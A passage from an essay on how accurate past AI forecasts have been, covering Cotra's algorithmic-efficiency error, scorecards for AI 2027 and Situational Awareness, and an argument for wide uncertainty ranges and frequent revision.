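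Forecasters can also be right about most parts of a model and still get the answer badly wrong. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the world from the amount of computing power it would need. According to a later review, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the review put the real figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7 times at her rate and 243 times at the review's. Cotra had said she was least sure of this number.

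| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Progress was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, removal of carbon dioxide in 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Slower |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Slower |
| 2025 survey, SWE-bench Verified at year's end | 88% | 81% | Slower |
| *AI 2027*, OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly faster |
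| Tournament superforecasters, mathematics gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | It happened | Faster |
| Cotra, yearly gain from better algorithms | 30% | 200% | Faster |

Forecasts can also misjudge how unevenly AI's abilities will be spread across different kinds of work, not only how fast it will improve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such error. Its author had expected AI to manage programming tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were cheap and easy to check, but the real figure seems to be around 20 times.

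### A wrong date and a wrong outcome

Some forecasts fail only because they are early. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT expected people to buy computing as a public utility by the 1980s, but cloud computing arrived about 30 years later than they expected. Alan Kay predicted in the 1970s that personal computers would transform computing, and he was about 20 years early.

The forecasts made in 1892 did not come true even with extra time. Pneumatic tubes had not become a main form of transport by 2022, and trade has still not ended war.

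The grading of *AI 2027* depends on this distinction. A single figure such as 65% can correct a scenario only if events happen in roughly the order described, just at a different pace. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the graders thought they would probably have heard if that had happened. The merger may still happen, which would mean the scenario was early, but if it never does, no change of pace will correct the error.

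*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to call. The prediction it judged wrong was that open-source models would fade. The essay's argument about international rivalry partly depended on that prediction, which concerned who would have powerful AI.

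Errors about dates matter a great deal to anyone preparing for advanced AI, because a government can do more in ten years than in two. But they hardly affect the overseer argument, whose premises could all still hold if superintelligence came in 2060 instead of 2030. The argument would have a much more serious problem if superintelligence arrived on time but could not prevent all harm, and checking the accuracy of predicted dates would not reveal that.

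When a forecast has to be put off again and again, that is a reason to doubt that the event is possible at all, but it is far from proof. For most of the history of AI, sceptics saw human-level AI this way, and recent forecasts suggest that they were wrong.

### What the record justifies

Tetlock's nuclear specialists knew something about the world 25 years ahead. A government that had listened to them in 1997 would have watched Pakistan and North Korea more closely than Sweden. Some people still conclude that forecasters should stop, and an article in Communications of the ACM ends by suggesting that the most useful answer to a request for a prediction is often "I don't know." That is good advice for someone who would otherwise make up a date, but as a general rule it would discard useful forecasts like those of Tetlock's specialists.

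The record justifies giving wide ranges, and wider ones for more distant dates. Cotra's figure for algorithms was wrong by a factor of about 2.3 after one year and 65 after five. A forecaster who can't say whether a quantity will grow by 30% or 200% a year should give a range that covers both, even if it looks embarrassingly vague by the fifth year.

It also justifies frequent revision. After one year, Cotra could have seen that efficiency had tripled, raised her estimate and removed most of the error from her forecast for the next four years. Averaging many people's forecasts also helps, and in Tetlock's data it helped most at 25 years, where individual errors were largest.

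Forecasters can revise their forecasts only if they keep getting results to check them against. AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so nobody will be able to score those forecasts fairly if governments or companies deliberately slow it down. As the previous section explained, forecasters will get no results about the world after a singularity until it is too late to use them. They should therefore give their widest ranges for that period, but a forecast that a superintelligence will certainly end all harm allows for no uncertainty.
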